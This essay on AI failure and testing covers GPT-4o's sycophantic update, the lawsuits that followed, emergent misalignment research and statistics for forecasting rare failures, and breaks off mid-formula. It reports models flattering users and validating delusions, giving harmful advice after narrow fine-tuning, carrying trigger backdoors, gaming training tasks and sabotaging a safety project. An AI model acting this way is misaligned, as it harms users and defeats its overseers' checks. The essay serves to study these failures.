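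OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The details come from the company itself, but much of what it admits is unflattering.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

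OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a request several times, *reward signals* score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

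The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A user wants to put all her savings into a doubtful business and asks for an opinion. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If w is the weight on quality, the total reward is

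w × quality + (1 − w) × approval

With w at 0.8, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. With w at 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64, and training now pushes the model towards flattery. This switch happens once w falls below 0.625, although the answers are the same and nobody has decided that the model should flatter.

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published the actual weights.

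### Why the update passed its checks

OpenAI also tested the combined model on prepared questions before release, and the results of these *offline evaluations* generally looked good. It then ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it.

That was weak evidence, because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test. Users also rate an answer soon after reading it, before someone like the woman with the business plan can know whether the advice was good.

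Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for it either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and with questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results than to a few testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

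The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' complaints and its own data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced much of the effect by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

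### What people already knew about sycophancy

Researchers had described the problem before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants and found all five sycophantic. They also examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the 2025 episode describes the same mechanism, in which a model exploits its raters' quirks instead of improving its answers.

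OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release checks.

OpenAI therefore failed largely in what it prioritised and measured. It knew the general danger and had decided how the model should behave, but it did not measure whether the model behaved that way before releasing it. There was also some failure of foresight, since nobody seems to have predicted that this combination of changes would have such a strong effect. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. A sycophancy test could have shown that the new model flattered people more than the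 old one, even if nobody had predicted the effect of the changes or the growth in personal use.

### How many users are in distress

Six months later, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT conversations showed signs of serious distress. The figures below come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
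|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, whereas the share of messages also includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people with explicit signs was

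0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

The same calculation gives 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure The Decoder also reached. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the groups together would count them twice. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may return.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. Among hundreds of millions of people, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. OpenAI does not give its error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that 800,000 users are expressing suicidal intent and that a detector finds 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everybody else, that adds about 480,000 people. The detector then flags the same total of 1.2 million, although four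 in ten of those people are not at risk and it has missed 80,000 who are.

Above all, the estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. It may comfort some of them and make others worse, and researchers cannot tell these groups apart by counting conversations. To measure the effect, they would need to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, or none, and find out how they were doing weeks later.

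OpenAI also does not say how often ChatGPT answered badly before its October update. It estimates that the update reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but a 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Even if only 1% of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

### The lawsuits

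Courts have to consider causation one person at a time. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint* (2025) claims, among other things, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. The family alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing them. Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so his parents' case concerns earlier versions of the model.

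Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI could have prevented some of the harm with a tool it already had.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post titled *Helping people when they need it most*. In it, OpenAI admitted that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. The admission was general, and OpenAI did not accept responsibility for Adam's death.

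More families sued. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate claims that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate case in federal court, which OpenAI failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In another suit, lawyers from the Tech Justice Law Project claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing and that a young man's death was a foreseeable result.

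In April 2026 a woman asked a court to protect her from a former boyfriend, claiming that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The judge did not decide whether her claims were true.

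Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 30 January 2026 to coordinate the California state cases so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The Superior Court of California's order (2026) covers cases from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge took over.

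By the hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is reasonable, because a complaint presents one side's account. But much of the evidence about what OpenAI knew and tested is in the company's own files, and the families may need the court's help to get it.

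The number of lawsuits does not measure how often ChatGPT has contributed to a death. Many families will never read a relative's conversations, and some of those who sue may be wrong about the cause. But the lawsuits and the right to sue under California's SB 243 both give OpenAI a financial reason to look for this kind of harm.

### What the Preparedness Framework covers

Nine days before the flattering update, OpenAI revised its main policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It has three "Tracked Categories", which the company tests for before relevant releases: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development too.

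To become a Tracked Category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. *Severe* means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also has five "Research Categories" for dangers it is still learning to assess, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests. None of the eight categories, Tracked or Research, is about a chatbot's effect on the person using it.

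An earlier version of the framework had included persuasion, but OpenAI moved it to other policies, including the Model Spec and restrictions on political campaigning (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons "entirely unpersuasive" and quoted the old Critical level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Keeping the category would probably not have caught the April update, because persuasion means changing people's minds and GPT-4o was telling people they were already right.

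The tests that OpenAI added to its standard safety checks in October 2025 work quite differently from those in the framework.

| | Preparedness Framework | Tests added in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Psychosis, mania and delusions; emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
| What they measure | What the model is able to do | How the model answers in difficult conversations |
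| Smallest harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Result | A level that requires particular safeguards | A score that OpenAI considers before release |

OpenAI already had standard tests on suicide and self-harm, which is why those subjects are missing from the right-hand column.

One reading is that OpenAI focused its framework on the wrong risks. It had written thresholds, an advisory group and a board committee for dangers that had not yet happened, but it had no sycophancy test for a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. The company's own account supports this reading. It wrote that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it already tracked.

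The harm might even be large enough to meet the framework's threshold. Among 800 million users, 2,000 deaths or grave injuries would be one for every 400,000 people. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT has done damage on that scale, or measured it well enough to rule it out. Harm spread so thinly can be easy to overlook, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks.

The other reading is that catastrophic thresholds and product safety are rightly separate. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. The criterion about remedies also separates the two fairly well, because OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model in about a day, while nobody can withdraw a released virus. That distinction is less comforting to a family whose child has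 died. A capability threshold is also a poor way to detect sycophancy, since a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable.

The case for separation is stronger, provided that product safety has the same power to stop a release. It lacked that power in April 2025, when OpenAI treated the testers' unease as an opinion to weigh against the update's popularity, whereas a High score on biological weapons would have required safeguards. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality, deception and reliability, even when it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. That promise fixes the more important weakness if the company keeps it under commercial pressure.

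Later policy has not brought the two together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and Europe's code of practice, adds a category for harmful manipulation. Its examples are election interference and other campaigns to influence public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Like SB 53, the framework counts more than 50 deaths in a single incident as a severe harm, so deaths that each followed a separate conversation would not count.

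### Whether the new tests reduced failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's report on the model's safety tests, compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance.

Part of that rise may come from how OpenAI chose the questions. It built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not giving ideal answers, so the August model was bound to score badly. A new model could do better on those questions without being much better in general. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

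Psychiatrists and psychologists provided a better check. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. This is a real improvement, though smaller than the test scores suggest. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so even experts were often unsure what ChatGPT should have said.

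In November 2025, the next model did slightly worse than October's on both new tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI released it anyway and said it would keep investigating. The company's A/B tests were too small to show clearly whether such rare failures had become more common among real users.

OpenAI later replaced fixed conversations with simulated users who react to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, gives these shares of answers that complied with its policies:

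| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Answers on all three subjects improved, either greatly or slightly, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the gains on self-harm did not last. In these deliberately difficult conversations, 2.4% of GPT-5.2's answers on self-harm broke the rules, compared with 8.7% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.3, found them largely similar, and reported no increase in bad answers during trials with real users. *GPT 5.5*, a blog post by thezvi, also found no improvement on these subjects and pointed out that the tests measure only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy.

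Ten days after releasing that system card, the company described a further safeguard. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in tests on suicide and self-harm that ran across several conversations. It does not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe responses remain. The method does address a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025, that a request may look harmless unless the model remembers what the user said before.

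The newest results are encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains in conversations where signs of self-harm emerge only gradually. With protections for under-18s switched on, the model also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at handling teenagers' emotional reliance and self-harm.

The results make it likely that ChatGPT now handles these conversations better than GPT-4o did. The tests helped by letting OpenAI notice when a new version got worse, but OpenAI also retrained its models with clinicians' help. Almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wrote the policies, chose the conversations and used its own models to grade many of the answers. An independent group could repeat the tests with conversations OpenAI had never seen. It would also have to follow what happens to users after they close the app to learn whether fewer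 people come to harm.

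## An experiment whose result experts did not predict

OpenAI could have tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy, because researchers had already described the problem. *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper released by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, reported a failure that nobody was testing for. The team trained language models to write insecure computer code, and some of the models began to praise Nazis, recommend overdoses and call for AI to enslave humanity. The team named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Nature published a version of the paper in 2026. Before first releasing it, the team asked other researchers how surprising the results would be.

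### Training on bad code

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, training it further on a small dataset to specialise it. Betley's team did this with about 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for ordinary programming help, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without warning the user. Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI, the team's senior author, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the users came across as novices who might run the code without suspecting anything.

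The researchers then asked open questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or which historical figures to invite to dinner, and had another model score the answers. When a user complained about a husband, the fine-tuned model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

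The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The lower figure is fairer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had registered the larger set beforehand but picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts.

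The effect varied considerably between models. It was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, was among the most affected. Evans, quoting from memory, said the newer GPT-4.1 did much worse than GPT-4o on the eight questions, perhaps 60% compared with 20%.

### What the comparison models show

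The team fine-tuned models on other datasets to check whether training on any code would have damaged the model, or whether the new model had simply stopped refusing harmful requests.

| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Misaligned 5.9% of the time on the registered questions |
| Secure code for nearly the same requests | Misaligned about 1–2% of the time at most |
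| Insecure code that the user wants for a security class | Almost no misalignment on ordinary tests |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Very little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misaligned only with the trigger |
| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Some misalignment |

The second row rules out programming as the cause. The fourth row shows that the effect differs from a *jailbreak*, which makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. The jailbroken model would explain how to build a bomb but rarely volunteered anything malicious, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

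In the most informative comparison, the user asks for insecure code for a security class, so the assistant deceives nobody. With that change, most of the misalignment disappeared. The misalignment therefore depended on the assistant slipping vulnerabilities to someone who had not asked for them, not on the vulnerabilities alone. Evans thinks this may be why weaker models were less affected, since a model has to recognise both the flaw and the user's ignorance of it.

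This makes it harder to check training data for danger. A reviewer who looked only at the code would find security holes in both datasets but could not tell which one would make the model recommend poison.

### How the team found it, and what other researchers expected

The team found this effect by accident while studying, in late 2024, whether models can describe their own behaviour. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recounts that he asked the insecure-code model how well it was aligned with human values, though he can't remember why, and that it rated itself much lower than the original model did. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when they asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, one of the answers was clearly misaligned.

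They could easily have missed it. OpenAI's screening system had rejected an earlier version of the training file, and Betley had to remove suspicious examples until it passed. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000 the effect is very weak. Even with the full set, the final wording of the question about humans and AI gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

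1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 90% for 45. Betley is sure that he made far fewer than 100.

Before publication, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. It gave them a long list of plausible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked them to judge how surprising each would be. Evans wrote in his announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

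This design guards against hindsight bias. After the paper appeared, many people on social media said the result was obvious, but the respondents had to give their answers without knowing which outcomes were real.

The survey is still limited evidence. Evans called it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and he didn't include the number of respondents or their scores in his announcement. The surprise ratings also can't be read as probabilities, because one respondent might call a one-in-ten outcome highly surprising while another might reserve that rating for a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

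In one respect the survey made prediction too easy. Respondents only had to judge outcomes somebody else had thought of, while a developer has to think of the experiment first. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Evans that he would not have thought to test for this.

Colin Fraser, a commentator on AI, had made a vaguer prediction, that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him. Thezvi also mentions a 2024 paper which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, a clue that training could change many behaviours at once. But a tester could not have learned from either the prediction or the paper to ask a coding model about dinner guests.

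The survey also covers only one project, which the team wrote up partly because the result was surprising. The survey shows that experts can miss a large effect, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require collecting forecasts for a whole year's experiments, including the dull ones, and comparing them with the results.

### Why it happens, and whether anyone can detect or reverse it

Evans explains the result in terms of the character that a chatbot plays. A model learns from its original training data to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes it play a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then rewards whatever makes such code more likely. The model could do this by playing a generally malicious assistant or one who is malicious only about code, but the second character hardly ever appears in the original data.

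A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose that the generally malicious character starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the narrowly malicious one with 1 in 100,000, and that both write insecure code 90% of the time. After one example, the ratio between them is

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9) = 100

It was also 100 before, and more examples of insecure code will not change it, because both characters explain them equally well. This calculation shows why training only on code can produce a broad change rather than a narrow one, though fine-tuning does not literally perform the calculation.

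OpenAI's researchers found evidence for this inside the models. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with particular content or behaviour. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a "misaligned persona" feature controls the effect. The researchers could make a model misaligned by strengthening this feature, or make it behave better by weakening it. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before problems appeared in a sample of their answers. A little further training on good examples largely reversed the effect.

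The feature is only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become weaker in the misaligned models, and that restoring some of them also improves behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on particular test questions afterwards.

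Reversal is less complete than it first seemed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Strengthening an activation pattern associated with honesty reduced this rate only to 21–24%.

Training that appears to remove misalignment may instead hide it. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model passed the standard tests but still gave some misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding examples. Evans said that the security-class version has a similar "wrinkle".

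He also described a dataset of ordinary recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained poisonous ingredients. A model trained on it suggested freelancing when a user asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the user asked about making money in the maritime industry. This fits the account of characters, because the harmless recipes make a narrowly malicious character more plausible. Few safety testers would think to ask maritime questions. Evans considers current methods of looking inside a model too weak to replace tests of behaviour.

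### Replications and failures to replicate

Other groups soon reproduced the effect with better datasets. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used datasets that included bad medical advice and risky financial advice. It reports that small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and that the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

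The results with insecure code are more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, the large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of their training runs. Three more showed it in one run. This is good evidence that the effect isn't universal. It doesn't show that small models are safe, since Ed and Anna's datasets misaligned much smaller models.

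Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that the misalignment comes from too much training and can be avoided. But they found the safe stopping point by repeatedly testing for misalignment, which a developer could not have done before anyone knew the effect existed. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen model also did about as badly as the fully trained one.

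Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how easily models recover from misalignment. They trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent the second round of bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden changes inside the model, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not reliably accompany bad behaviour.

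The measured rates also deserve caution because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different model scores the same answers or when researchers use a different threshold for a bad answer. An early replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, offered a different interpretation of the result. GPT-4o rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be written by a human than the original model's, which suggested that training had removed a filter on ordinary human opinions. That might explain some crude remarks, but not why a model would answer that AIs should rule the world.

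Another objection is that no company would train a model on thousands of bad examples and nothing else. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that such narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Evans's best reply is an Anthropic experiment that used a setup close to the company's normal coding training. The model learned to exploit loopholes in some of the tasks, and then became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers used the model on their own safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

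### Known and unknown failures

A failure type is *known* when somebody has described it well enough to write a test for it. Emergent misalignment was unknown until November 2024, although anyone who fine-tuned GPT-4o on the right data could have produced it earlier. Experts did not predict it, but testing for it is now routine. Rao and colleagues asked their model the eight questions 50 times each and repeated this throughout its training. Once testers know what to look for, they can also try to forecast how often it will occur.

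None of this helps with a failure that nobody has described. If a model passes every existing test, we know only that those tests found no failures. Even Sara Hooker, who later rejected the extinction claim, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that nobody can anticipate every way a large model might go wrong.

Knowing about one failure helps researchers find similar ones. Evans's team had seen that bad examples could change a model's whole character, so they asked whether harmless ones could do the same. They trained a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and it began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. But they discovered another case by accident, when a model trained on nineteenth-century bird names answered other questions as if it were living in that century and expressed views about women from that period.

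Anthropic was also surprised in 2026, more than a year after Betley's paper, when some of its internal models without safeguards turned out to be partly misaligned. Like other companies, Anthropic uses such models to find out what dangerous tasks a model can perform. They are supposed to help with any request but have no harmful aims of their own. The published work had described a closely related problem, but somebody still had to think of checking these models.

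Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called the original result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that models connect many kinds of good behaviour with each other. If training on a few good examples spreads as widely as training on bad ones, developers would not have to foresee every situation. Evans is wary of relying on this, since models often generalise in ways nobody expected.

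For now, developers can reserve some testing time for asking open-ended questions and examining odd results that fit no existing category. This would have improved the odds of finding emergent misalignment sooner, but it does not let developers estimate how many other failures remain. They can also limit what a new model can damage, which does not require them to predict how it will fail.

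## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even when developers know which failure to look for, it may be too rare to show up in testing. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day, so the failure can still happen many times a day.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that a tester runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is

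(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls as the failure rate p rises. It reaches 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use the *rule of three*, which takes 3/n as an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. The rate may be much lower, or even zero, but showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests with no failures.

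The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 100 questions give much less information than 10,000 separate questions. Somebody also has to judge the answers. If a grading program does this and wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, three billion tests will produce 3,000 false alarms for staff to check.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before chatbot developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure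 rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If engineers know nothing else about a program that has run for some time without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running that long again. They would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it even odds of another billion. Aircraft makers had good reason to want failure rates this low, since even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

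Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because common faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to make the program reliable enough for flight, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean tests are weaker evidence once the program has changed. The same is true of AI models, which companies update often. OpenAI's tests of one version of GPT-4o, for example, were only indirect evidence about the next.

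AI developers can run many tests at once. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that faster computers had made much more extensive testing possible. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results. They also denied having proposed a single numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. A chatbot company can easily afford the 30,000 tests without a failure that would show a failure rate below one in 10,000. Three billion tests would be much harder to afford, especially if each new version needed them again.

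### Why long tasks are harder to test

An AI *agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. If it can choose from 20 actions at each of ten steps, the number of possible sequences is

20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion

Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 325 years. Developers can estimate the overall failure rate without doing this, because the rule of three depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible sequences. But a random sample can easily miss a harmful sequence, and an attacker looking for one does not choose sequences at random.

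Long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to fail. If the chance of failure at each step is p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.1%, this is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Butler and Finelli used the same formula for flight software that processes ten or more inputs every second. They pointed out that the formula assumes a constant chance of failure, and that testing would be even harder without that assumption.

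An agent's steps are often not independent. If it saves a wrong figure early in a task, it may use that figure in every later calculation. It may also detect and correct a mistake, so a failed step does not always lead to a failed task.

Failures can also be concentrated in difficult tasks. Suppose one task in ten is difficult, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and the others never fail. The average chance per step is still 0.1%, but only 6.3% of 100-step tasks contain a failure, and only 10% of 1,000-step tasks. The total number of failures is the same as before, with about ten in each difficult 1,000-step task. A developer who knew only the average per step could not tell whether 10% or 63% of 1,000-step tasks would contain a failure.

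Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with backup programs. When separate teams write software for the same job, an input that makes one program fail is often difficult for the others too. In experiments, using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. This matters for a developer that uses one AI model to check another. If each model misses 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only one in 10,000 will get past both, but many more will get through if both models find the same actions hard to recognise.

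### Using near misses to make a forecast

Recording only whether each test passed or failed loses useful information. A model may refuse two harmful requests in testing, even though it would answer the first once in 10,000 attempts and the second once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, uses such differences to forecast failures that have not yet appeared.

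The method starts with the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a given query, asked once, produces a specified unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate p by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers. To use less computation, they can instead choose one specific bad answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probability p of producing a harmful output. A larger set of queries usually contains a more dangerous worst case, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Jones and colleagues measure how quickly the highest p rises with the number of queries in a small test set, then extend the trend to a larger one.

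They first turn each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

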